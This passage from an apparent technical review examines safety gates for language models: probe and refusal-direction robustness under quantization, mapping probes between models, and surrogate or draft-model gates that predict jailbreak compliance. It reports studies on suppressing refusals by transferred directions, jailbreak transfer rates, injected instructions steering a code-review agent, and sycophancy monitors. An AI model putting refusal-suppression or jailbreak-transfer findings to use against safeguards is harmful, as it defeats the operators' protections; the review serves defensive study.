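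expected cosine ≈ δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d and ρ = δ/σ

More prompts or a wider separation between the classes raise the floor, and more coordinates lower it. Varshney measured ρ at six layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has d = 1,536, using 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts. It ranged from 33 to 61. At layer 16, where it was highest,

κ = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627

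floor = 1 / (1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994

So two halves of the same prompt set, run through the same model, would already give directions with a cosine of about 0.994. When Varshney split the real data, the cosine was within 0.001 of the formula's prediction at every layer. With ρ = 10, n = 512 and d = 4,096, the floor is only 0.76, so a cosine of 0.95 would be well above it.

Varshney applied this to Chhabra and Khalili's cosine of 0.996 and judged it uninterpretable because their paper does not report n, but their description of the experiment gives 128 training prompts per class. The missing quantity is ρ for Llama-2-7B, which Varshney estimated from the Qwen measurement in two ways. If ρ stays at 61 in the wider model, then κ ≈ 118 and the floor is 0.967. If ρ grows with the square root of the width, to about 100, then κ ≈ 313 and the floor is 0.987. The published cosine is above both floors,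 which weakens the criticism, though both estimates rest on a much smaller model from another developer.

The direction may still have moved even if the cosine is above the floor. Chhabra and Khalili used the same prompts for the original and the copies, so both directions shared most of the sampling error, and an unchanged model would score almost exactly 1. The comparison suggests that quantization moved the direction less than choosing new prompts would have. Engineers already accept that much uncertainty when they build a concept direction, so this is fairly reassuring for a gate.

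Varshney then compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with its quantized copies, using 89 prompts per class. A quantized model's estimates might be noisier, so Varshney measured the noise for each copy by repeatedly splitting the prompts in half and comparing the directions estimated from the two halves.

| Copy | Cosine with the 16-bit direction | Typical cosine between halves, within the copy | Result |
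|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 0.9999 | 0.9827 | No movement detected |
| 4 bits | 0.9647 | 0.9803 | Rotation |

Varshney's rule was to call a rotation only if the cosine fell below the copy's own typical value by more than two standard deviations. For the 4-bit copy, one standard deviation was 0.0052, so the cut-off was 0.9803 − 0.0104 = 0.9699, and 0.9647 is below it. At 8 bits the rule could not have detected a drop smaller than about 0.01 from the typical value, so Varshney reports no detected movement and does not claim that the direction is identical. (The rounding in this experiment was simulated and affected only the weights.)

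A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to a rotation of about 15 degrees, which can have little effect on a gate. The class means are cos 15° ≈ 0.96 times as far apart along the old direction as along the copy's own direction, so using the old direction loses only about 4% of the separation. A real rotation at 4 bits is therefore compatible with the tiny AUROC changes Duan measured.

### Narrow features are more fragile

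Quantization may harm a rule built on narrow concepts, such as file deletion, more than a probe for a broad concept such as harmfulness. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma-2-2B to quantized copies of that model. A feature counted as surviving if its values on the same text had a correlation above 0.9 between the original and the copy. At 8 bits, 99% of the active features survived, compared with 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits.

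Duan used a very simple form of rounding, and the 4-bit copy was much worse at predicting text, so better quantizers should do less damage. The 6-bit result is harder to dismiss, because that copy predicted text almost as well as the original. Most features that sometimes reached high values survived, but most weak ones didn't. An engineer who writes rules on individual features should therefore choose strong ones and check each on the copy.

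*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* took autoencoders trained on the original Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters and used them to rebuild the activations of 8-bit and 4-bit copies. For the smaller model, the share of variation that the autoencoder failed to reproduce rose only from 0.35% to 0.38% at 4 bits. A rule would need the same features to be active in the copy, and the paper acknowledges that its result does not show this. An autoencoder can accurately rebuild a copy's activations from different features than it would use for the original.

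### Shifted scores and old thresholds

Duan's AUROC results don't show whether a gate can keep its threshold. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score moves by the same amount. Suppose two harmless prompts score 1 and 3 on the production model, two harmful ones score 5 and 7, and the gate blocks prompts that score above its threshold of 4. If every score is 2 lower on the quantized copy, the harmless prompts score −1 and 1 and the harmful ones score 3 and 5. The harmful prompts still rank higher, so the AUROC is still 1.0, but the one that scores 3 now gets through.

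Varshney calls this kind of change translation. In attenuation, the part of the activation that separates the classes shrinks relative to the rest of the variation, so the classes overlap more. Varshney built artificial data with 64 coordinates to see what each change would look like. The slope and R² in the table come from a straight line fitted to predict the altered scores from the original ones. R² is 1 if the points lie exactly on the line and lower if they scatter around it.

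| Change along the probe's direction | Slope | R² | AUROC | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.804 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Large translation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.804 | 0.550 | 0.719 |
| Attenuation to 0.6 of the original | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.759 | 0.675 | 0.685 |
| Attenuation to 0.3 of the original | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.670 | 0.579 | 0.635 |

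After the translation, the old threshold was barely better than guessing, but AUROC did not show the drop. Setting a new threshold recovered 91% of the lost accuracy. After attenuation, a new threshold recovered only 17% to 37% of what a retrained probe would have recovered, because moving a threshold cannot separate groups that overlap.

These changes are artificial, so they show what AUROC can miss but not how often real quantizers cause such changes. But in Varshney's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, projections onto the original refusal direction did shrink, averaging 0.933 times their former size. If a prompt scored 4.1 on the original model and the threshold was 3.9, the prompt would score about 3.8 on such a copy and pass.

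Gates set for a very low false-positive rate are especially sensitive to a uniform shift in scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution and the threshold lies 3.09 standard deviations above their mean, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If quantization raises every score by half a standard deviation, the threshold lies 2.59 standard deviations above the new mean and the rate rises to 0.48%. Among a million harmless prompts, the gate would block about 4,800 instead of 1,000.

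Engineers should therefore recalibrate every gate on the exact copy that will run. They can send a few thousand prompts through both the full model and the copy, score both sets of activations with the same probe, and fit a line to the pairs of scores. If the points lie close to the line, a new threshold is enough. This holds even if the slope isn't 1, because stretching all the scores evenly doesn't change their order. If the points scatter widely, the engineers should fit a map like Duan's or train a new probe on the copy's activations.

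Fitting the line separately to harmful and harmless prompts is also worthwhile, because quantization could shift the two groups by different amounts. A probe trained on the copy from the start does not need this comparison with the full model, but engineers still have to reset its threshold whenever they change the quantizer.

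## Experiments that carry probes between models of different sizes

A smaller model in the same family takes less compute to run as a surrogate, but the production model's probe can't run on it unchanged because the two models' activation vectors differ in length and coordinates. Engineers can fit a map that estimates the large model's activations from the small model's, then apply the original probe to those estimates instead of training a new one.

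### Fitting a map

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same texts through both models and save the activations at a chosen layer of each. If the models share a tokenizer, every token gives a pair of vectors. If they don't, engineers can pair one vector per text, such as the last token's.
2. Fit a map that brings the first vector in each pair as close as possible to the second, usually by minimizing the squared error.
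3. Apply the production model's probe to the mapped vectors.
4. On new prompts, compare the results with those of a probe trained natively, meaning on the activations of the model it reads.

The simplest common choice is an affine map, which multiplies the surrogate's vector s by a matrix A and adds an offset b:

estimate of the production model's vector = As + b

Suppose the surrogate's vectors have two numbers, the production model's have three, and only the production model can decode a certain cipher. The surrogate then has the same activation for a coded request as for random letters.

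| Prompt | Surrogate | Production model | Mapped estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Harmful request in plain English | (2, 0) | (1, 2, 4) | (1, 2, 4) |
| Random letters | (0, 2) | (3, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 2) |
| Harmful request in cipher | (0, 2) | (3, 2, 4) | (3, 2, 2) |

For a surrogate vector (s₁, s₂), the best-fitting affine map gives the estimate

(1 + s₂, s₁ + s₂, 2s₁ + s₂)

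The map is exact for the first two prompts. The last two have the same surrogate vector, so any map, however complicated, must give them the same estimate. The squared error is smallest when the third number of that estimate is 2, halfway between the true values of 0 and 4. If the production model's probe blocks any prompt whose third number is above 3, it blocks both harmful requests when it reads the real activations but lets the coded one through when it reads the estimates.

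The estimates also lie on a plane in the three-dimensional space, because their third number always equals twice the second, minus the first, plus 1. Similarly, the outputs of an affine map from a layer of width 2,048 to one of width 4,096 can vary in at most 2,048 independent directions.

Going from three numbers to two is easier in this example. The formulas s₁ = p₂ − p₁ + 1 and s₂ = p₁ − 1 recover the surrogate's vector exactly from the production model's vector (p₁, p₂, p₃). Converting a surrogate vector to the larger model's space and back therefore loses nothing, but converting the production vector (3, 2, 4) to the smaller space and back gives (3, 2, 2).

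Moving a single linear probe doesn't require the whole map. Fitting the production probe's scores directly to the surrogate's activations by ordinary least squares gives the same result as using the map, which in the example is 2s₁ + s₂. The result is a linear probe on the surrogate, so it can't separate labelled prompts better than the best linear probe trained there. But fitting it requires no labels, only text that both models can process. A full map is more useful when there are many probes to move.

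### Stitching models together

Model stitching tests a map between two models' activations by running text through the first model up to a chosen layer, converting the activations with the map, and using the second model's remaining layers to predict the next token. Chen and colleagues jointly fitted affine maps in both directions for three pairs of models. They penalized both the squared error and any failure to recover the original vector after mapping it to the other model and back.

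The table shows the loss in predicting the next token of web text, where lower is better.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Start small, finish large | Start large, finish small | Large, through small, back to large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

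A gate that applies the production model's probe to a surrogate needs to map the small model's activations to the large model's. A model stitched in that direction never predicted text better than the small model alone, and for Gemma it was much worse. There, loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, which means the typical probability given to the correct next token fell from about 9% to 4%.

The smaller width explains only part of this. Mapping Gemma 2 9B's own activations down to the 2B model's width and back raised the loss by 0.30, while starting from the 2B model's activations raised it by 0.92. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from differences in what the two models had computed by that layer, as with the cipher in the example. The opposite round trip, from small to large and back, raised the loss by less than 1% in all three pairs.

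Chen and colleagues also trained linear probes on Pythia 70M for eight two-way classification tasks, then applied them to Pythia 160M activations mapped to the smaller model's space. Average accuracy was similar to that of probes trained directly on Pythia 160M. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to develop probes with less compute by using a small model, but the transfer runs in the wrong direction for a surrogate gate, because the larger model still had to process every text, which a gate is supposed to avoid.

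How well a direction transfers between models depends on the concept. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the researchers computed a direction for each of a set of European languages from the difference between mean activations on that language and on English. They then steered each model with the other's directions, which means shifting its activations along them while it writes. None of the 163 test prompts asked for a particular language, so a reply in the target language was evidence that the steering had worked. The transferred direction worked about as well as the model's own for many languages but barely worked for many others. Transfer tended to work better for more common languages.

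A similar split appeared in the features of a sparse autoencoder moved from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. Features that responded to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, mostly transferred well, while features that responded to meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Harmfulness depends on meaning, so a feature that detects it may transfer badly even if the average feature transfers well.

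### Why a linear map might exist

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for why such simple maps work at all. They propose that models trained on similar data with the same tokenizer learn a common set of features, and that each model's activations are a linear projection of those features into a smaller space. If u is the shared feature vector for a text, then

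small model's activation = Pu + b

large model's activation = Ru + c

where P and R are matrices and b and c are offsets. An affine map from the small model to the large one subtracts b, reconstructs u as well as it can, and applies R and c. It can't recover any part of u that P discards.

The derivation assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength on the same text. This is reasonable for a request that both models understand, such as one about dogs. It fails for text that only the larger model can decode, and a surrogate is already least reliable on those prompts.

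To test the hypothesis, Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps between models and used them to transfer steering directions from small models to larger ones. In one example, they transferred a direction for dogs from Gemma 2B to Gemma 9B. When they added it to the larger model, which had been continuing a passage about religion and fear of change, the continuation turned to dog-catchers, fleas and obedience training. They conclude that the maps can preserve the effects of steering.

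They also compared sparse autoencoders for the two models and found that one set of feature vectors was closer to a linear transformation of the other than random vectors would be. They paired features by their position in each autoencoder's list, but separately trained autoencoders have no obvious reason to list their features in the same order, so the steering results are stronger evidence.

### Rotations between model families

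The hypothesis covers models with a shared tokenizer and similar training data, but maps can work without either. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) moved concepts from Gemma 2 2B to models from other families, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They started with a sparse autoencoder on layer 20 of Gemma whose features already had plain-language descriptions. Because the models' tokenizers differed, they kept only each feature's highest value over each of 500,000 short texts, which gave one vector per text for each model.

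Their best map came from a method called orthogonal Procrustes. It finds the rotation or reflection that brings two sets of vectors closest together:

minimize the sum of |y − Qx|² over all pairs (x, y), with Q orthogonal

An orthogonal map preserves lengths and angles, so it can't stretch one direction and shrink another as an affine map can. If the two spaces differ in width, the orthogonality condition can hold on only one side. In the two-number example, the recipe and the plain harmful request are 2 apart in the surrogate and about 4.5 apart in the production model, so no orthogonal map could match both exactly. Puri and colleagues first scaled every vector to length 1 to remove overall differences in size. Requiring the map to be orthogonal makes the fit to the training pairs worse, but stops the map from magnifying small, noisy differences.

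To test how well steering directions worked after translation, Puri and colleagues compared them with native directions computed from Llama's own activations, using ten concepts such as gardening, video games, and dogs and cats. A language model judged whether each output expressed the concept. The faithfulness score is 0 if steering makes no difference and 100 if every output expresses the concept.

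Averaged over five layers of Llama, native directions scored 37.8 and translated ones 32.2. Random directions scored about 2.5. The gap between native and translated directions varied a lot by layer, with translated directions 14 points behind at layer 19 but slightly ahead at layer 3. Ordinary linear regression did far worse than Procrustes, averaging 4.6.

The amount of data used to fit the map also matters. Another test took concepts that individual neurons in Llama were known to detect and used the map to look for the right neuron, with a score of 1 meaning that the right neuron always came first. Procrustes scored 0.36 after fitting on 1,000 texts, 0.85 on 10,000 and 0.97 on 500,000. Linear regression also scored 0.85 on 10,000 texts but fell to 0.03 on 500,000. A transfer may therefore fail because of the fitting method rather than a lack of shared structure between the models.

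These are good results for models from different developers, but the concepts were everyday topics. Getting a model to write about gardening is easier than detecting a request for help with a crime when the request avoids the obvious words.

### Maps that combine several layers

Each map so far pairs one source layer with one target layer. In October 2026, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* introduced MATCHA, which estimates each layer of the target model from a mixture of all the source model's layers, with weights that depend on the prompt. For one target layer, the mixture might be 20% of layer 9, 50% of layer 10 and 30% of layer 11. A linear map shared by all layers then converts the mixture to the target's width, and a small neural network adjusts the result.

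The researchers fitted MATCHA to last-token activations from about a thousand general prompts. They tested it on all 42 ordered pairs of seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. When the source had fewer layers than the target, the real activation closest to the mapped one belonged to the right prompt 81% of the time, compared with 69% for a similar map that paired single layers by relative depth. Limiting MATCHA to one source layer per target layer made it clearly worse.

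MATCHA's gain over relative depth was smaller when probes were transferred between models. Linear probes were trained on each target model to detect when a model was about to answer a trivia question wrongly, then applied to mapped activations from the source model. When the source had fewer layers than the target, the AUROC was 0.693 with MATCHA and 0.664 with relative depth. When the source had more layers, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.658 and 0.654. The experiment compares only different maps, so it does not separate the loss due to mapping from the difficulty of the task.

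Those averages are also an imperfect guide to size, because the paper counts a model as bigger if it has more layers. Qwen2.5-3B, with 36 layers, counts as bigger than Llama 3.1 8B, with 32. In one transfer from a small model to a much larger one, Llama 3.2 1B to Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC was 0.662. The transferred probe is also meant to replace a probe on the source model, so it is meant to detect the source model's own wrong answers. A gate would need to predict the production model's wrong answers from the surrogate's activations.

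The researchers also computed a refusal direction in one model from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then transferred it to another model to suppress refusals there. They fitted the maps without using any prompts from the refusal data. The table shows four transfers from a small model to a large one. The numbers are the percentage of harmful AdvBench requests for which a safety classifier judged the larger model's reply unsafe.

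| Direction from | Used in | MATCHA | Relative depth | Last layers matched | Plain neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 75.6 | 19.2 | 23.8 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3 | 38.6 | 96.6 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.7 | 22.0 | 17.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 5.0 |

Directions did not always transfer between models of the same family. The direction from the smallest Llama worked well in the largest with two of the maps, but the direction from the smaller Qwen failed in the larger one with all four. The choice of map could also determine whether a direction worked. In the second row, MATCHA had almost no effect, while matching the two models' last layers removed nearly all refusals.

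Across all 42 pairs, MATCHA's results on AdvBench ranged from 1.7% to 90.5%, and it was the best method for only ten pairs. It averaged 43%, compared with 31% for relative depth and 45% for the plain neural network. That network had been much worse than MATCHA at matching activations to the right prompts, so a map's reconstruction quality is a poor predictor of how well a particular direction will transfer.

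Steering is in one respect a stricter test than a gate needs, because a direction may separate harmful from harmless prompts without controlling refusals. A map that fails at steering could therefore still carry a useful probe. Engineers would have to test the transferred probe directly, ideally on the same labelled prompts and at the same false-positive rate as the native probe.

### When a gate can use a map

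Fitting any of these maps requires activations from both models, but afterward only the surrogate has to process each new prompt. An operator who can use the production model only through another company's API can't collect its activations, so the customer running Hurd's canary model could not fit a map, though the provider could. The MATCHA paper lists the need for both models' activations as a limitation, along with the need for a separate map for each pair of models.

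An operator who has the production model's weights can often make a quantized copy instead of mapping activations between models. This is simpler because the old probe usually still works on the copy. A map makes more sense when even a 4-bit copy would take too much compute to run in front of the production model. For example, gpt-oss-20b shares a tokenizer and chat format with gpt-oss-120b, so an engineer could pair their activations token by token to fit a map. That would be a much larger jump than in these experiments, where the largest model was Gemma 2 9B.

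The texts used to fit the map should resemble the prompts the gate screens. Chen and colleagues fitted their maps only to general web text and suggest fine-tuning them on chat-formatted data as a next step. A least-squares fit gives the most weight to whatever varies most in its training texts, so if those texts contain no jailbreaks, the map may not preserve the differences needed to detect them. Engineers also need to refit or at least retest the map whenever either model changes.

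Even a very accurate translation would not show that the two models act on a concept in the same way. Kadadekar's quantized copies refused far less often than their originals, even though their refusal directions had hardly changed. Models of different sizes have also had separate safety training, so an operator who wants to predict compliance still has to test the scores against the production model's responses.

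## Tests against the production model's behaviour

Few studies test whether one model's activations predict what another model will do. The closest ones predict wrong answers to quiz questions, opinions that change after a hint, or an agent's decisions about code. None uses a small model's activations to predict whether a much larger model will comply with a harmful request, so operators have to judge a surrogate gate partly by results from these related tasks.

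### The same model in a changed context

Oldfield, Im and colleagues measured how much accuracy a monitor loses when it reads a rerun of a conversation instead of the original run (*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, October 2026). They tested Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemma-4-31B, with written reasoning switched off.

The main task concerned sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Each prompt contained a forum post and asked whether the post's author was in the wrong, with A for yes and B for no. The researchers ran every prompt with and without a hint from the user, such as "I think the author is in the wrong". They kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. The monitor had to tell whether the model had answered differently without the hint.

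The monitor consists of small LoRA matrices that switch on only after the conversation ends. The adapted model then replies yes or no to a follow-up question about whether the answer would have changed. The monitor can use every layer and token of the conversation, so it is much more flexible than a linear probe on one layer.

Oldfield and colleagues trained one monitor on the original conversations and three on altered versions. All four had to predict what happened in the original run. The table shows their AUROC and that of two simpler methods.

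| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on the original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Monitor on the same conversation with a system prompt calling it a replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on the same text packed into one user message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Monitor on a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
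| Answer margin, no monitor | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Asking the model directly, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original conversation gave the best result for every model, but its lead over the best altered version was only 0.004 to 0.014. For Gemma-4-12B, the 95% confidence interval for the lead included zero.

The answer margin measures how strongly the model preferred the hinted answer. The hint may well have changed the model's answer if the probabilities were 0.6 for the hinted answer and 0.4 for the other, but it probably didn't if they were 0.99 and 0.01. The margin did nearly as well as the monitors, but a gate can't use it because it comes from the production model's own output.

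In the second task, an agent retrieved a proposed code change that contained an injected instruction to accept it. The monitor had to tell whether the agent would have rejected the change without the instruction. The original run again scored about 0.01 higher than the best altered version on both Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-12B. The answer margin was much less reliable here, with an AUROC of 0.56 on Qwen and 0.82 on Gemma.

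In 13% to 17% of the sycophancy test cases, paraphrasing the post changed the answer the model gave without the hint, and therefore the label. All methods did worse on these cases than on the rest, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower. The monitor trained on original conversations did best on these cases for all four models, often with a larger lead than on the full test set.

These results don't show that a surrogate would do nearly as well as the production model. All the reruns used the same model with the same weights, whereas a surrogate processes the same text with different weights. The monitors also had the model's answer, which even the altered versions of the conversation included, while a gate has only the prompt. In a further test on Qwen3-14B, the monitor had to predict the effect of a hint the model had not yet been given. The original run still helped, but this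 monitor too had the model's answer to the prompt without the hint.

The paraphrase result gives some reason for caution, because the AUROC fell by 0.07 to 0.10 when a model with identical weights read different words with nearly the same meaning. A surrogate reads the user's exact text, so it avoids that loss, but its different weights could cause another, which this experiment did not measure.

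### Predicting one model from another

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used one model's activations at the last token of a question, before any answer was generated, to predict whether another model would answer correctly. They trained each probe on the target model's own right and wrong answers. A surrogate gate could use the same method to predict compliance instead of correctness.

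The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematical problems. A follow-up added Qwen3-32B. The table shows the AUROC of a probe on the target model minus that of the best probe on any of the other three models. Negative numbers mean that another model's activations gave the better prediction.

| Target model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | HotpotQA, all questions | HotpotQA, models disagree |
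|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.021 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.012 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.006 | +0.015 |

The last row is the most relevant to a gate, because the target is about four times the size of the models used to predict its mistakes. Across all questions combined, a smaller model's activations predicted the 32-billion-parameter model's mistakes slightly better than the larger model's own activations did.

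Much of this success comes from questions that are easy or hard for every model. Pairs of the three smaller models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. Suppose a probe perfectly predicts whether a surrogate will answer correctly, and the surrogate and the production model agree on 80 of 100 questions. The probe is then right about the production model on those 80 questions, without using any information about it, and wrong on the other 20.

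When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions on which the two models disagreed, the target's own activations had a small but fairly consistent advantage on factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. The target's activations had no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because a problem's difficulty depends more on its structure than on what a particular model has memorized.

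However, both probes can perform poorly even when the model's own probe has a small advantage over an outside one. The published figures imply that for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, the best outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.73 on all questions but only about 0.50 on those where the models disagreed. Gemma's own probe reached about 0.53 on the latter. These are averages over layers, and choosing the best layer increased the lead of Gemma's own probe from 0.034 to 0.081.

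The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable a quarter to two fifths of the way through the model, and kept growing. A surrogate made from only the first layers of the production model would therefore lose most of this advantage. Probes on an embedding model, which only turns text into vectors, did slightly worse than probes on the target model for factual questions and equally well for mathematics.

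### When one model refuses and the other answers

Mishra and colleagues applied a similar test to refusals. For each pair of their 15 models, they looked at the prompts that exactly one of the two had refused. If the pair is a surrogate and a production model, the production model answered every one of these prompts that the surrogate refused, and refused every one that the surrogate answered. Any score s therefore satisfies

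AUROC of s for the production model's refusals = 1 − AUROC of s for the surrogate's refusals

On prompts where the surrogate and the production model disagree about whether to refuse, a score that predicts the surrogate's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 predicts the production model's refusals with an AUROC of 0.3, which is worse than guessing. A score that predicts the surrogate's refusals better on these prompts therefore gives the operator worse predictions of the production model's behaviour.

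The researchers turned this into a measure of whether a score is specific to its model. Let π_A be the AUROC of model A's score for A's refusals on the prompts where A and B differ, and π_B the AUROC of B's score for B's refusals. Then

Π = π_A + π_B − 1

If both models give every prompt the same score, Π is exactly 0, because a score that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.6 must predict B's with 0.4. For comparison, Mishra and colleagues used each model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal as the score, which gave a Π of 0.45 on one set of prompts and 0.49 on another.

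By this measure too, scores at the last template token followed each model's own decision, while harmfulness scores at the last instruction token were largely the same across models. A surrogate's score at the last instruction token should therefore be close to the production model's, but it only assesses how harmful the text is.

Even readings of a model's own activations detected only moderately more harmful prompts than its refusals did. With thresholds set to flag as many harmless prompts as the models refused, readings at the template token caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models refused 32%. Part of that gain came from replies that hedged or declined in unusual words, which the researchers had counted as answers because they matched none of the refusal phrases on their list.

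### Forecasting the production model's answer

A surrogate's activations can also be used to predict the activations the production model will have while it writes its answer. He and Jiralerspong (2026), in *Context-Answer Metamodels*, trained networks to predict a model's average activations over its whole answer from activations on the prompt alone. When both sets of activations came from Qwen3.5-9B and the networks were trained on 500,000 prompts, the best point forecasts explained 88% of the variation between prompts in ordinary chat data, and 76% and 72% in two datasets absent from training.

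The next test replaced the target models' prompt activations with those of Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller model. With 100,000 training prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's activations predicted the answer activations of Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B almost as well as those models' own prompt activations did. This is the most encouraging cross-model result so far, because Gemma comes from another developer and has a different tokenizer.

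Much of the variation in answer activations probably reflects the answer's topic, language and format, which any competent model can predict from the prompt. If the topic explains 80% of the variation and the choice between helping and refusing explains 2%, a forecast that captures only the topic could score 0.80 while containing no information about compliance.

The researchers checked whether their forecasts contained information about behaviour. They trained probes on real answers to recognize unwanted behaviour, such as deception or content about self-harm, then applied the probes to forecast activations. This worked better than predicting the behaviour directly from the prompt in all four groups they tested, though some gains were small. However, Qwen3.5-9B forecast only its own answers in this test. Repeating the test with the forecasts from Qwen2.5-7B would come close to testing a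 real surrogate gate.

### Compliance that no prompt reading can predict

Some of a model's behaviour is not fixed when it finishes reading the prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same jailbreak prompt 100 times, with random sampling, and recorded whether it complied. They chose Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Mistral-7B because these sometimes complied and sometimes refused. Most of the other models they tried either nearly always complied or nearly always refused.

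Linear probes on the first ten tokens of the reply predicted the outcome well in Llama and Gemma, but much less well in Mistral. The signal was strongest in Llama's later layers and in Gemma's early and middle ones, so a layer that works in one model may not work in another. Mistral's replies were unevenly split between complying and refusing, so its weaker result is less certain.

All 100 runs of a model shared the same prompt activations, so even a gate that read the production model's own activations could not have predicted which runs would comply. A gate can only estimate the probability of compliance. If a model complies with a prompt 30% of the time, the ideal score is 0.3, and the operator has to decide whether that is high enough to block the prompt.

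In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues compared many prompts using cruder measurements, such as how much of the model's attention went to the jailbreak text. The results were nearly identical whether the model complied or refused. A surrogate's activations can therefore show that a jailbreak is present without showing whether it will work.

### Reading the surrogate's replies

An operator can also let the surrogate answer the prompt and inspect the answer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate of this kind, based on the observation that jailbreaks written for one model often work on others.

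The researchers first measured how often the same jailbreak prompt works on both a large model and a small one. They used three automated generators to turn 50 harmful requests into 30,000 jailbreak prompts aimed at Llama-3-70B, Qwen1.5-72B and Phi-3-medium, then gave the prompts to six draft models with 125 million to 1 billion parameters. Attacks from one generator, GCG, worked on both the large and the small model in up to 88% of cases. For AutoDAN, another generator, the highest rate was 53% and most were below 20%.

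The gate itself used one of two draft models, OPT-125M or SmolLM-135M. It works in three steps:

1. The draft model writes 20 replies to the prompt.
2. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, labels each reply as safe or unsafe. Refusals by the draft model also count as signs of a harmful prompt.
3. The gate blocks the prompt if more than 15% of the replies are flagged, which means at least four of the 20.

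The gate can block a jailbreak that works on the draft model only some of the time. If each of 20 replies independently has a 30% chance of being flagged, at least four are flagged about 89% of the time, which is enough to block the prompt. If the chance is 10%, the gate blocks the prompt only about 13% of the time. Real replies to the same prompt resemble one another, so the actual figures would differ, but attacks that rarely work on the draft model will usually get through.

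Cai and colleagues compared the gate with Llama Guard 2 reading only the prompt. With OPT-125M as the draft model, the gate's rate of missed attacks was 32.4% lower on average. The standard deviation was 32.92%, larger than the average, so the benefit depended heavily on the attack and the production model. The reduction averaged 57% for GCG and under 8% for AutoDAN. When Llama Guard read both the prompt and the production model's finished reply, the gate's average reduction relative to it was 17.4%, with a larger standard deviation of 44.65%.

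The gate took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds to block an attack, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 seconds for Llama Guard when checking only the prompt. Checking the production model's finished reply took up to 8.8 seconds for Phi-3 and over 334 seconds for Qwen1.5, mostly because the model had to write the reply first.

All three methods passed about 98% of harmless prompts. A false-positive rate of 2% is far too high for a gate that works alone, and the true rate may be higher. An appendix gives an accuracy of 95% with a threshold of 20% of replies. The main tests used a threshold of 15%, which should block more harmless prompts than a threshold of 20%.

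This evaluation counts every attack prompt, whether or not it succeeded against the production model, so it measures how well the gate detects attacks. Only the earlier transfer study compares the two models' responses. Two of the three production models were AWQ-quantized copies. Since 4-bit quantization can sharply reduce refusals, the transfer rates might differ for the full-precision originals.

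### Replies, votes and activations

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, built *Canary* (unrelated to Hurd's canary model), an output-based gate in which smaller models judge the input instead of responding to it. Three models each read an untrusted document and return one word, "harmful" or "harmless". They have no tools and follow a written policy that defines harm for the task. The gate forwards the document only if at least two models vote "harmless", so a missing or malformed vote has the same effect as a "harmful" vote.

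In June 2026, GitHub Next tested Canary on 590 inputs, including changes to software packages and conversations with injected instructions. Half of the inputs were harmful. The best trio of models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, missed four of the 295 harmful inputs and blocked none of the harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8, used alone, missed three and also blocked no harmless ones. The trio used more tokens (31 million, against 19 million for Opus) because three models had to read every input.

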